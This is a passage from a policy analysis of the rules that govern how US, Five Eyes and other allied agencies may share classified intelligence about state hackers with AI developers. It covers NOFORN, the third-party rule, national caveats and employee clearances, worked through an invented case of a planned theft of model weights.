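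Even in an emergency, the intelligence has to go from government to government. The agency should release as little as possible, remove details about sources where it can, and get a promise that the recipient won't pass it on. It also has to tell the originator within 24 hours, or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days after the release. Norway's government could learn of the planned fire within minutes, but Norwegian officials would need permission to warn the manager at Narvik, so a sensible agency would give that permission with the intelligence.

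### Classified military information

Classified military information, which the Defense Department originates or controls, falls under the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), not Directive 403. The department's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) applies the policy within the department and divides this information into eight categories. One is military intelligence, which means military information about foreign countries.

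The category excludes national intelligence. A National Security Agency report on a hacking group would normally follow Directive 403, even though that agency is part of the Defense Department. An Army study of a foreign military's hacking unit might follow the military policy instead.

The military rules are similar in outline but stricter in places:

- There must be a "clearly defined" benefit to the United States.
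- The official who approves disclosure must represent the part of the department that originated the information, and can't exceed the classification limits in an annex to the policy.
- Only the Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary or an interagency committee can grant an exception.
- Before a foreign national sees anything, that person's government must give a security assurance about them.
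- Officials may not promise or imply to a foreign government that information will follow until they have approval.

The requirement for a security assurance does at least account for the individual who will read the information. But the assurance comes from a government, so a developer can't provide one for its own engineer. A Lawfare article also criticizes the policy's benefit test as ambiguous, because it is unclear who should judge the benefit and whether a broad US interest is enough.

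The RAND study *Charting a Path to Thoughtful Allied Space Power* (McClintock, Radin and colleagues, 2024) compares the intelligence and military disclosure systems and concludes that inconsistent rules are a serious barrier to working with allies. An intelligence agency can share another agency's report if the markings already permit release, but a military organization can share only its own information. A warning that combines an Army study with an intercepted message could need approval under both systems.

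The Defense Department's inspector general recommended that the department update its foreign disclosure policy to reflect current offices and responsibilities (DoD OIG, 2023). The underlying national policy seems to remain in force, since ODNI's January 2025 directive on intelligence diplomacy still makes an exception for it.

### Do officials overuse NOFORN?

Critics say officials often mark information NOFORN when they could safely share it. Some senior American officials agree. General Doug Schiess, who ran a US Space Command component that works with allied officers, said the marking was sometimes necessary but had lately "become too universal", according to SpaceNews.

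The best public evidence comes from *Space Operations*, a July 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It describes a 2022 Pentagon memorandum that called incorrect use of NOFORN an obstacle to working with allies. Senior allied officers on exchange with US forces told GAO they had to hand tasks to junior American colleagues because they weren't allowed to see the information. Defense One (2025) reported from the same audit that countries that had taken part in earlier US space exercises missed one because the plan behind it couldn't be released to them.

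GAO also heard that intelligence agencies sometimes required further approval before Space Command could send allies information already marked as releasable to them. If the same happens with cyber intelligence, a warning may be slow to reach an ally even if its REL TO marking lists that country.

None of this shows how often officials use NOFORN wrongly. Space operations are a special case because they involve a lot of secret technology. I know of no public count for intelligence on hackers.

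Inspectors general have looked at classification more broadly. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) compares reviews of 13 federal agencies, in which inspectors found instances of over-classification at five agencies in 2013 and three in 2016. The inspectors reported no rewards for accurate classification and no penalties for errors. The intelligence community's inspector general (IC IG) noted in its *Evaluation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2014) that five of six intelligence organizations inadequately trained the people who apply classification markings.

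These findings fit the explanation Byman heard in interviews, which is that officials risk punishment for sharing too much but almost nothing for sharing too little. Many of the people who make disclosure decisions in the Defense Department are analysts with minimal training and plenty of other work, so NOFORN is the safe choice. One foreign intelligence official said that information his service had given to the Five Eyes later came back labeled NOFORN. That may not have been due to excessive caution, because NOFORN is the default for unmarked information from a foreign government.

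Byman's interviews concentrated on problems, though most of the people he spoke to also valued what the United States shares. The complaints extend to very close partners. An official involved in AUKUS, the defense technology pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed in 2021, told Byman that arms sales and defense cooperation had improved dramatically but that "intelligence has not kept pace". The Strategist's *US–Australia information sharing* argues that the allies should use the pact to reform their sharing rules.

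The main argument for leaving the decision with originators is that they suffer the harm from a leak. They usually know best what they would lose, which might be a person's life or a collection system worth billions of dollars. Byman accepts this and adds that Chinese and Russian spies threaten shared intelligence more than terrorist groups did. The argument is especially strong when the intelligence concerns state hackers, who may work for the same services that are trying to read allied reports.

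But if a warning stops a theft, the developer keeps its weights, while the originating agency may get little in return for risking a leak. An originator could therefore refuse too often even if it judges the danger to its sources perfectly. This is a good reason to allow an appeal to the Director, who can weigh both sides, though an appeal is slow and somebody has to care enough to bring it. The case for caution is much stronger for the intercepted message than for the two server addresses, which many victims could have found in their own records.

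*Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022), an Atlantic Council brief, proposes removing NOFORN restrictions for Five Eyes personnel who work inside US intelligence agencies and making finished intelligence releasable to the Five Eyes by default. British officials would then see more warnings sooner, and could ask earlier for permission to pass them to a developer. A developer's engineer in London would still need separate permission, and the change would not help Norway or Switzerland, which are outside the Five Eyes.

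A narrower and perhaps more realistic fix is blanket approval to share certain types of information. The Pentagon got such approval from an intelligence agency for a small group of allies, which avoided delays, according to GAO. An agency could do the same for the server addresses and malicious files that hackers use against AI developers, and let the allied governments pass them to the companies.

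## What limits do the Five Eyes partners place on one another's intelligence?

US approval is enough only if all the intelligence in a warning is American. Suppose that in the invented case Australia found the two servers and Britain worked out how the group broke into its earlier victim. Either government could then refuse to let a company see its part of the warning. The Five Eyes partners share a great deal, but each can hold intelligence back from the others, limit how they use it, or reserve it for its own citizens.

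### What the partners agreed to share

No single treaty gives each member access to the others' files. The partnership grew out of a signals intelligence agreement, now known as UKUSA, that the United States and Britain signed on 5 March 1946. According to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, the two countries wrote and revised appendices over the next ten years. Some deal with Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

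The NSA's declassified file *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) includes a revised text from October 1956. Negotiators from the NSA and Britain's GCHQ had agreed on it informally, and the boards that supervised signals intelligence in the two countries still had to approve it. The text is a good guide to the original terms, but it is seventy years old and later secret arrangements have probably changed much of it.

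The 1956 text covers only communications intelligence, which comes from intercepting and studying foreign communications. The two agencies promised to continuously give each other what they intercepted, decrypted and translated, without waiting for a request. A human source's report on the hacking group would fall outside the agreement, as would server addresses that a victim found in its own logs.

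Either side could ask to leave particular intelligence out of the exchange, but the other had to agree. A partner could withhold a method or technique without the other's consent if its special interests required it, as long as it described the method or technique well enough to convey its significance. Both sides promised to keep exceptions to a minimum, and either could end the agreement by giving notice.

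Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but the United States and Britain did not treat them as outsiders. To take part, they had to accept its rules on outsiders, security and commercial use. Even then, the NSA normally needed Britain's consent to pass a British report to any of them, and GCHQ normally needed American consent to pass on an American one. The NSA and the Australian agency could also withhold material from each other in special circumstances.

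### Does the ban on commercial use cover a warning?

The 1956 text has a clause on commercial use that could matter to an AI developer. Each time either side wants to give information from intercepted communications to a person or body "that will exploit it for commercial purposes", it must first notify the other side and get its consent. On a literal reading, the clause also covers intelligence that a side intercepted itself, so the NSA might need British consent to share its own intercepts with a company.

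It seems strained to say that an AI developer exploits intelligence for a commercial purpose when it uses it to protect its model weights. "Exploit" suggests making money from the intelligence, for example by using an intercepted message to win a contract, while a developer that blocks a hostile server only avoids a loss. A cautious lawyer could still argue that the purpose is commercial, because the developer is a business and its weights are among its most valuable property.

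Another agreement of the period supports the narrower reading. In a 1950 security agreement, which the US State Department has published, the American chiefs of staff promised not to "exploit" British military information for non-military production. They were evidently worried about companies using British secrets to make things.

Some warnings could more easily be exploited commercially. Microsoft, the customer at Narvik, also sells security services. If it added the group's server addresses to a product for paying customers, it would arguably be exploiting the intelligence. A developer's sales staff could also use a report of a break-in at a rival. An agency could deal with most of this by stating in writing that the company may use the warning only to defend its own systems.

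If officials applied the clause to defensive warnings, the need for consent each time would make it hard to grant the blanket approvals that could speed up sharing. No public document shows whether the clause is still in force or whether anyone has applied it to a warning about hackers.

### The third-party rule

Under the third-party rule, a government that receives intelligence from another does not pass it to anyone else, including companies in its own country, without the supplier's consent.

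Suppose GCHQ sends Washington a report on the group's methods, and an American analyst uses one paragraph of it in a US assessment. The FBI then wants to brief the developer's head of security in San Francisco. The American originator can approve the use of the American paragraphs, but the FBI has to ask Britain about the British one, even though the head of security is a cleared American. Britain might agree, refuse, suggest vaguer wording, or allow the briefing on condition that the information stays in San Francisco. If the head of security later wants to tell her British colleague in London, someone has to check whether Britain's consent covers that colleague too, because Britain may have agreed to only one recipient, even though the intelligence is its own.

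The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), guidance for British security officials, limits Britain's use of a partner's classified information to the purpose for which the partner provided it, unless the partner authorizes another use. It also bars officials from passing even unclassified information from a foreign government to a third party without specific authorization. A British official with an American report about an attack on Google DeepMind therefore has to ask the US government for permission before using it to warn the laboratory's staff in London. Warning them without permission may be a crime, because section 3 of Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers damaging disclosures of confidential information from other states.

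For communications intelligence, the 1956 UKUSA text divides the decision by recipient:

- The US board approves recipients in the United States.
- The British board approves recipients in the Commonwealth outside Canada.
- Either board can approve Canadian recipients.
- Both boards must approve anyone else, including individuals.

Under this scheme, Washington could perhaps have cleared a British intercept for an American company without asking London, unless the commercial clause applied. An official today would be unwise to rely on that. Sharing the intercept with the Norwegian manager at the data center would have required approval from both countries.

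The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2024) requires all originators of jointly produced material to consent in writing before its release. A warning that combined Australian server addresses, a British account of the break-in and an American intercept could therefore need three approvals, and the AI developer might have to wait for the slowest.

Britain could instead brief the London office while the FBI briefs San Francisco, so that each government would need only its own approval. But the two offices might not be able to discuss what they were told, since the British engineer would still need British permission to share it with her American colleague. This would matter a lot if the warning concerned a suspected insider who had worked in both offices, but it might matter little for a server address, which each office could check against its own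 records.

A better approach is for the supplying agency to consent to release in advance. All British government information sent to a foreign government carries a "UK" prefix, and the originator can add a note setting conditions for release. GCHQ could use that note to let the FBI share the information with one or more named developers. No public document shows a British agency doing this for an AI company, but the existing rules seem to allow it.

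The FBI may also be able to avoid the problem by finding the information independently. If it finds the same server address in an American victim's logs, it doesn't need Britain's consent to share it. It would still have to make sure the warning didn't reveal what Britain knew.

### National caveats in Britain and Australia

A partner can also keep intelligence from the other four with a national caveat, a marking that restricts access to the partner's own nationals or to named countries. The best-known British caveat is UK EYES ONLY. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), officials can use it only on Secret and Top Secret material, and no foreign national may see material marked this way without the originator's consent. The Cabinet Office describes the test as "nationality only", so a US security clearance does not make someone eligible.

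For a developer headquartered in San Francisco, UK EYES ONLY reverses the usual problem with NOFORN. A cleared British engineer in London might know about a threat that she can't describe to the American who runs the company's security. A British employee at headquarters would probably not get the report either. Except to British embassies and similar posts, officials may send UK EYES ONLY material abroad only in exceptional circumstances, and only where they can strictly limit access to British nationals.

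Officials can widen the group with markings such as UK/US EYES ONLY or FIVE EYES ONLY. In the invented case, FIVE EYES ONLY would make the American and the British engineer eligible by nationality, but not the Indian citizen in Zürich, the Norwegian manager, or a French researcher who sits next to the British engineer.

Britain does not allow national caveats on Official information, its lowest classification. This is an advantage over the US system, which lets agencies mark some unclassified warnings NOFORN. A British agency can limit an Official warning to one organization by writing the organization's name followed by USE ONLY. The agency should specify whether that name covers the whole multinational group or only its British subsidiary.

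AUSTEO ("Australian Eyes Only"), one of Australia's three main release caveats, limits information to Australian citizens. According to *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (2025), a fact sheet from AGSVA, the Australian government's vetting agency, the originator can reconsider the marking case by case. The originator might remove the most sensitive details or replace AUSTEO with a looser caveat. Even the edited version can't go to a foreigner without the originator's agreement.

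AGAO stands for "Australian Government Access Only", but the Australian Government's *Policy amendment* allows the Department of Defence and all members of the national intelligence community to share AGAO information with Five Eyes representatives on exchange, attachment or a long posting in their organizations. An American analyst on exchange in Canberra might read an AGAO report that she couldn't send to her old office in Washington. An Australian who works for a private AI developer may have less access than she does, because the Department of Defence describes AGAO as a restriction based on government employment.

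The third caveat, REL, lists approved countries, much like the American REL TO, but the Australian defense rules let officials release the information to a listed country's cleared citizens or "entities" if Australia has a suitable security agreement with that country. The Australian defense department's definition of a foreign entity includes companies as well as individuals, unlike the US definition. A report marked REL AUS/UK/USA could therefore reach a cleared British engineer without a new decision on foreign release, provided that she had a need to know and the security agreement covered the purpose.

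The department and its related agencies also have a more generous default than the Americans, treating their own information without a release caveat as releasable to all five partners, though the department still recommends asking the originator. The Atlantic Council brief by Corbett and Danoy proposed something similar for finished US intelligence. Australia has since updated its general security policy, with a new edition in July 2026, according to the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), so officials should check the current details.

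### Comparing the five countries' caveats

The markings CANADIAN EYES ONLY and NEW ZEALAND EYES ONLY reserve information for each country's own nationals. Google DeepMind has offices in Montreal and Toronto, so the Canadian marking could keep a warning given to staff there from reaching London or California. Canada and New Zealand may not treat dual nationals or partner staff as Britain and Australia do.

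| Marking | Who may see it | Dual nationals | Partner staff on secondment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EYES ONLY | British nationals | Probably, since the policy refers to people with "a British nationality" | Only with the originator's consent |
| FIVE EYES ONLY (British marking) | Nationals of the five countries | Probably, if one nationality is on the list | Yes, if they are nationals of the five |
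| AUSTEO | Australian citizens | Probably, if one citizenship is Australian | No, unless the originator changes the marking or approves an edited version |
| AGAO | People in the Australian government, with an exception for some partner staff | Government employment is the main test | Yes, for Five Eyes staff at approved organizations |
| REL (Australian marking) | Citizens of the listed countries | Probably, if one citizenship is on the list | Yes, if their country is on the list |
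| CANADIAN EYES ONLY | Canadian nationals | Ask the originator | Ask the originator |
| NEW ZEALAND EYES ONLY | New Zealand nationals | Ask the originator | Ask the originator |

Everyone in the table must also have a suitable clearance and a need to know. British guidance normally allows dual nationals who hold British nationality to see a foreign partner's intelligence without the partner's prior approval, provided there is no actual or potential conflict of loyalty. The UK government warns that access to Top Secret material is likely to be limited to people whose only nationality is that of a country in the agreement. An engineer with British and Indian passports could therefore be eligible for an American Secret report but not a Top Secret one.

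### What a general security agreement does

A general security agreement is a treaty in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information to an agreed standard. Its main purpose is to make their classification systems compatible. Britain, for example, has no Confidential level, so it generally protects a partner's Confidential information as if it were Secret. An American warning marked Confidential could therefore be harder to circulate in London than in the United States, because British staff would need Secret clearance.

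The agreement doesn't oblige either side to share anything. A British official who wants to give an ally classified information must show a business need, confirm that the recipient needs to know, and get the originator's consent. The agreement helps meet the remaining conditions, which are that the ally is able and willing to protect the information and has accepted suitable security arrangements. Under Australia's defense rules, too, an agreement gives some assurance about protection, but officials still decide on each release.

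The United States and Britain have had a general security agreement since 1961. Neither government appears to have published it, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*, and the British government told Parliament in 2000 it was still classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it has special terms for companies. The 1950 agreement between the chiefs of staff gives some idea of what such security agreements contained. The Americans promised to keep British classifications, protect the information accordingly, and not disclose it to a third nation without British consent.

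Britain's general security agreements also cover information that passes between the two governments' contractors. A developer with a classified government contract may benefit from that, but one that only wants to protect its own weights may not count as a contractor. It may also not qualify for a British company clearance, which depends on a confirmed need to handle classified material.

### Norway, Japan and France

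Allies outside the Five Eyes can receive the same intelligence, but releasing it to them usually takes more decisions. The 1956 UKUSA text treats them as third parties, so releasing communications intelligence to any of them would have needed both American and British approval. Their citizens are also excluded from FIVE EYES ONLY material, wherever they work, unless the originator consents.

France and Japan were on the British government's March 2020 list of general security agreements, along with Bulgaria, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain. Norway and the United States were not. Britain may still be able to share intelligence with Norway, because the list leaves out other kinds of arrangement, such as those the Ministry of Defence negotiates for defense information. But a defense arrangement may not cover a warning about a private data center.

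Norway belongs to NATO, with which Australia has a security agreement, but Australia's defense department can use that agreement only to release information in support of NATO. To send the server addresses directly to Norway, the department would need a separate agreement with Norway or approval to release them without one. That approval requires a risk assessment and a promise from the recipient to protect the information. The department asks for 15 to 20 business days to process and approve a request, which is too slow for server addresses.

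France and Japan are better placed to receive a purely British warning, since their agreements with Britain already provide the security rules. Britain would still have to decide to release the report, and then to let the French or Japanese government tell a company. If the report included American intelligence, the United States would have to agree too. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* describes the wider Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes intelligence groups as extensions of the Five Eyes network, but they don't remove these requirements.

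A developer in Oslo or Tokyo may therefore do best to rely on its own host government for warnings. Norwegian officials can use Norwegian intelligence to warn the manager at Narvik without asking any Five Eyes government for permission. If they share that intelligence with Washington, the third-party rule gives Norway the same control over it that the United States expects over American reports, so the FBI would need Norway's consent before telling the developer's headquarters.

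### Strains in sharing since 2025

Intelligence sharing between the United States and its allies has come under strain since 2025, though officials have said little about it publicly. The clearest statement came from the Netherlands, which is not a Five Eyes member. In October 2025 Erik Akerboom, the head of the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service, said his country now shared intelligence with the United States "case-by-case", according to the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics. The firm also reports that Canada began to express reservations about cooperation, partly because of US actions in the Caribbean and concerns related to Russia.

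The five governments' official statements show continued cooperation. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that their June 2026 warning on frontier AI was a rare joint call to action. In August, the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) included a section on AI and national security. Such statements are weak evidence about secret sharing, because governments can agree on public advice while holding back sensitive reports.

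In March 2025 NBC reported, citing four anonymous sources, that some US allies were discussing whether to share less intelligence with the United States because of the Trump administration's position on Russia. Newsweek repeated that report and quoted an unnamed US military official who thought the Five Eyes had no value while Trump was president. In August 2025 US media reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had refused to give Washington's closest allies information from the Ukraine–Russia peace negotiations. The France 24 journalist Seibt (2025) noted that the United States had sidelined individual Five Eyes members before, including during the Cold War.

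In September 2026, Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* reported that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was looking for new partners to reduce British dependence on American data. The outlet is a specialist trade publication, and its report is not an official account of British policy.

Analysts disagree about how serious the damage is. In the 2026 opinion piece *Western intelligence cooperation is in crisis*, Larres says trust among the partners is at an all-time low. *Australia and the upending of US intelligence* (2026), from the Australian defense and security institute ASPI, calls for Australia to build more intelligence capabilities of its own. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the transatlantic relationship isn't collapsing, because a clean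 break would be disastrous for both sides. This view seems the most persuasive, since agencies that have depended on one another's collection for decades can't replace it quickly.

None of these reports concerns a warning to an AI developer. The quarrels have mostly been about Russia and US military action, and the partners still share an interest in stopping state hackers. But officials who are unsure how the US government will use their intelligence have a reason to add a caveat or take longer to agree to a request. If a British agency marked a report UK EYES ONLY instead of FIVE EYES ONLY, the developer's American security chief would not receive it, even if it was relevant to her company.

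The approach of the new US director, Jay Clayton, also matters. He took office in August 2026 (Atlantic Council, *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated*, 2026) and now has the final say when American agencies disagree about releasing intelligence to an ally, but he can't overrule Britain or Australia on the release of their own intelligence.

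## Which employees may be told?

Even if Washington and London agree that Britain may have the server addresses and the account of the earlier break-in, the developer still has to find employees who may be told, which depends on each person's citizenship, clearance and place of work. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, is the main American source on classified information held by companies. As of July 2026, it let US citizens apply for an ordinary clearance, while other employees could get at most a narrow exception that excludes intelligence.

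### US citizens, with or without a second passport

Before an American employee can get a clearance, her company has to show that access is essential for work on a classified contract. "Contract" here includes agreements and grants as well as purchases. The company may request only as many clearances as the work requires, and the Code of Federal Regulations forbids it to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer therefore can't request clearances for its whole security team just because a warning might arrive.

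The government can sometimes give an employee who is a US citizen temporary access before investigators finish her background check. This access normally lasts up to a year and can extend even to Top Secret information. The authority that controls intercepted communications would decide separately whether temporary access was enough for her to see the intercepted message about the insider.

An employee with US and British passports counts as American, because the rule defines a foreign national as someone who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States. DoD's advice on unclassified NOFORN information treats dual citizens the same way, but only if they are working for or on behalf of the US government. Someone whose whole job is to protect her employer's model weights might not meet that condition. But ODNI's rules for computer systems put a similar condition on everyone who uses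 NOFORN material, so the second passport may make little difference to whether she can be told. It is more likely to matter when she applies for the clearance, since the government's guidelines include foreign influence and foreign preference as factors, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes.

### How a limited access authorization works

Permanent residents can't get an ordinary clearance, however long they have lived in the United States, and NOFORN excludes them too. The same rules apply to a British citizen who works in California on a visa.

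The exception for both is a limited access authorization (LAA), which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information no higher than Secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government grants one only in rare circumstances. The employee must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract, and there must be no readily available US citizen who has a clearance or could get one. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve the LAA.

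The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles applications from defense contractors. According to DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, the process works roughly like this:

1. Before applying, the company gets a written disclosure determination from an authorized official, or an export license that the State Department has approved.
2. The official responsible for the contract endorses the application. The company sends it in with proof of the employee's citizenship and any clearance certificate from his own government.
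3. The company supplies an approved technology control plan, which sets out how it will limit what the employee can reach. DCSA won't grant the authorization without one.
4. Once DCSA approves the application, the employee fills in the standard security questionnaire. Investigators then examine his background as thoroughly as they would for Top Secret, though he will never see anything above Secret.
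5. The authorization covers one program or project and ends with it. If the employee sees classified information outside its scope, the government treats that as a compromise.

Non-citizens can't have temporary access while they wait for approval. Even if an AI developer met every condition, a warning about a theft planned for next week would probably be useless by the time the employee could read it. The developer may also be ineligible from the start, because protecting its own weights may not count as work under a government contract.

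### Why the authorization doesn't cover most threat reports

Speed hardly matters, because an LAA is not valid for "intelligence information". The Code of Federal Regulations lists that exclusion separately from Top Secret material, so it applies at Secret and Confidential too. In the invented case, all three paragraphs come from a US intelligence agency, so the British citizen in California couldn't use an LAA to read any of them, even the two that Washington has approved for Britain.

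Other exclusions would block many warnings anyway. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) doesn't cover communications security information, most NATO information, or anything that a disclosure official hasn't found releasable to the employee's country of citizenship. An Indian citizen who has lived in London for fifteen years could therefore receive only information releasable to India.

The rule also excludes information that another government supplied. DCSA's guidance, however, allows access if the supplying government consents in writing. A regulation normally outranks an agency's web page, so a company should get DCSA's position in writing before it relies on foreign consent. It is unclear whether Britain counts as a third party when the employee is British.

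Some Secret information about an attack may fall outside the intelligence exclusion. For example, if a law enforcement agency found the two server addresses in a victim's records during a criminal case, a lawyer could argue that they are evidence, not intelligence. That is a weak basis for showing a classified document to a foreign employee, and the agency would have to agree.

The rule does not limit an agency's power to give classified information under its own control to any individual it designates. So an agency could in principle brief the British engineer directly, outside the contractor system, but it would have to follow the presidential orders on access, the applicable disclosure policies and the report's markings. No public document shows an agency doing this for a foreign employee of an AI developer.

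### Employees outside the United States

A US citizen keeps her eligibility when the company posts her to London. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she may see classified information for a specified US, NATO or foreign government contract. The agency must send it through US government channels, and she would normally read it at the embassy or another place under US government control.

The same rule bars companies from assigning non-citizens to work abroad on programs that involve access to classified information. A British engineer who might just qualify for an LAA in California would become ineligible if she moved to London, even though the UK is the closest US intelligence partner. The ban suits a system that relies on the US government to oversee classified material overseas, but it works badly for a company that hires security staff where they already live.

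The London engineer could most realistically be told through her own government. The US government would release the report to the British government, which would confirm that she has a suitable British clearance, and the originator would have to agree that British officials may tell her. The Norwegian manager at Narvik would need an equivalent arrangement with Norway. The Indian engineer in Zürich is worse off, because the American originator might not accept an Indian reader even if the Swiss government decided to trust him. He will probably have to wait for an unclassified version.

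The London engineer could also travel to California for a briefing, if it is planned well ahead. The British government, usually through its embassy, would submit a visit request with an assurance about her. If the US government approved the visit, it would tell the host company how much it could disclose. The company is not allowed to tell her those limits, and normally is not allowed to give her custody of any classified material. If a visit doesn't support a US government program, the US government declines to rule on it, and the company needs an export authorization for the information.

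### British vetting and checks between governments

British vetting has three main levels. A Counter-Terrorist Check is mostly for people who work near sensitive sites or officials, and does not by itself give access to Secret files. A Security Check is the usual requirement for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting for regular access to Top Secret. An employee can apply only if a government department or an approved company sponsors her.

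Vetting officers need a history they can check. They usually look for about five years' residence in the United Kingdom for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, although they can accept less. An AI researcher who moved from Toronto to London two years ago may therefore have trouble getting cleared, even though Canada is a Five Eyes partner.

Vetting does not always require British nationality. The government reserves some posts for UK nationals, especially in the intelligence agencies, but a private developer's security job is not one of them. National caveats can still stop a French engineer with a British clearance from seeing a report.

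When a cleared person has to see another country's information, the two governments confirm the clearance with each other. DCSA describes how this works for a foreign national at a US company working on a NATO contract. The NATO body responsible for the contract writes a letter confirming that it needs the person. The company sends DCSA the letter, a copy of the person's passport and an information sheet. DCSA asks the person's own government to confirm the clearance, then notifies the company. A certificate from the employee is not enough, and every new contract needs a new letter.

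A check like this shows that the employee's own government trusts her, but it doesn't authorize her to read a particular US report. The NATO procedure also wouldn't help at Narvik unless the data center were doing work for NATO.

### The result for each employee

The table assumes that the originator has released a US intelligence report to Britain and that the employee has a need to know. A "yes" in the table applies only if the company and the room are also allowed to hold the report.

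| Employee | Ordinary US clearance? | May read the report released to Britain? | May read NOFORN material? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in California | Yes | Yes, once cleared | Yes, once cleared | Code of Federal Regulations, section 117.10(a) |
| Dual US and British citizen in California | Yes | Yes, once cleared | Yes, if working for or on behalf of the US government | Code of Federal Regulations, section 117.3, and DoD |
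| French citizen with a US green card | No | No | No | Code of Federal Regulations, section 117.10(k), and DoD |
| British citizen in California | No | Only through the British government, with US consent | No | Code of Federal Regulations, section 117.10(k) |
| British citizen in London | No | Only through the British government, with US consent | No | Code of Federal Regulations, sections 117.10(k) and 117.19(f) |
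| US citizen posted to London | Yes | Yes, for a specified contract and through US channels | Yes, on the same terms | Code of Federal Regulations, section 117.19(f) |
| Indian citizen in Zürich | No | No | No | Code of Federal Regulations, sections 117.10(k) and 117.19(f) |

DoD's advice on NOFORN concerns unclassified information. Applying its condition for dual citizens to classified reports is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

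### How many employees do these rules affect?

AI developers don't publish the citizenship of their staff. The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. The share of non-citizens is probably well below that, because the figure includes people who have since become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

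Newer figures use different measures. Just Security also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, and that some were Chinese nationals. She also estimated that just half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. The Washington Post reported her remarks in October, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

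These figures cover researchers or staff in general, but the people who most need threat intelligence work in security. Security teams may well have more Americans, particularly if they recruit from government. Researchers matter too, because they often know best how a model's weights move between machines and which unusual transfers have an innocent explanation.

The government would face the same shortage if it tried to recruit outside experts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists clearances as one of four barriers to hiring technical talent in an AI crisis, because the work will often require clearances that only US citizens can obtain.

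### Is citizenship a sensible test?

The case for caution got stronger in October 2026, when the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI over a listening device in a company conference room. Ma (2026) reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that the Justice Department alleged he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage by mid-October. An agency considering a warning about an insider has to ask who in the company might alert that person, and a foreign government can put pressure on employees who have relatives in its country.

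But foreign governments can recruit Americans too. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Citizenship is quick to check, but it is a crude guide to whether someone will leak a report.

US arms export rules already include an alternative to a nationality test. Just Security describes a provision that lets certain foreign organizations share defense technology with employees of other nationalities if the host government has cleared them, or if the organization screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. The screening covers regular travel, continuing contact with foreign officials and business ties. A similar test for low-level threat intelligence would admit a British engineer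 with no worrying contacts and exclude an American who has them. It would be less useful for the intercepted message, because the originator may reasonably want as few readers as possible.

### When the person who knows can't tell the person who must act

Suppose the FBI briefs the developer's cleared security chief in San Francisco on the server addresses, but the engineer who writes the detection rules is British and works in London. If the chief sends her the addresses, the chief has disclosed classified information. If the chief only asks her to "look harder at outbound traffic", she may give the request the same priority as the other forty in her queue.

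The chief can still take some measures without giving the reason. She could reset every employee's login, delay a planned transfer of weights, or require a second person to approve any large download. These orders work best when they are broad enough to look like ordinary caution. An order to block one address would reveal the address, and if one employee in London were suddenly restricted, his manager might infer most of what the FBI said. Before the briefing ends, the chief should ask the agents which instructions she may give and what she may say if someone asks why.

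An employee who receives a warning may be unable to share it with her boss. In a company with a US clearance, the senior manager responsible for the site, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all be eligible for access to classified information, and the last two must be US citizens, so somebody with authority should be able to hear a warning. But the company can formally exclude other executives from classified information, and some of them may control the money or the machines.

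Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British and works in London. A cleared American at Google could learn from a NOFORN report that hackers had reached DeepMind's network and be unable to tell him. She might persuade Google's American leadership to order a shutdown, but Hassabis, who would know best what a shutdown would disrupt and which systems to protect first, would not know the reason for it.

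### Small cleared teams

A developer can give the chief fewer reasons to ask an uncleared colleague for help by putting several cleared US citizens in roles where they can act on a warning themselves. A useful team would include someone who can search the logs, someone who controls access to the weights, an insider-risk investigator and an executive who can approve disruptive measures.

The developers are hiring people suited to receiving threat intelligence. Ma reports that Reuters, using figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, counted 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

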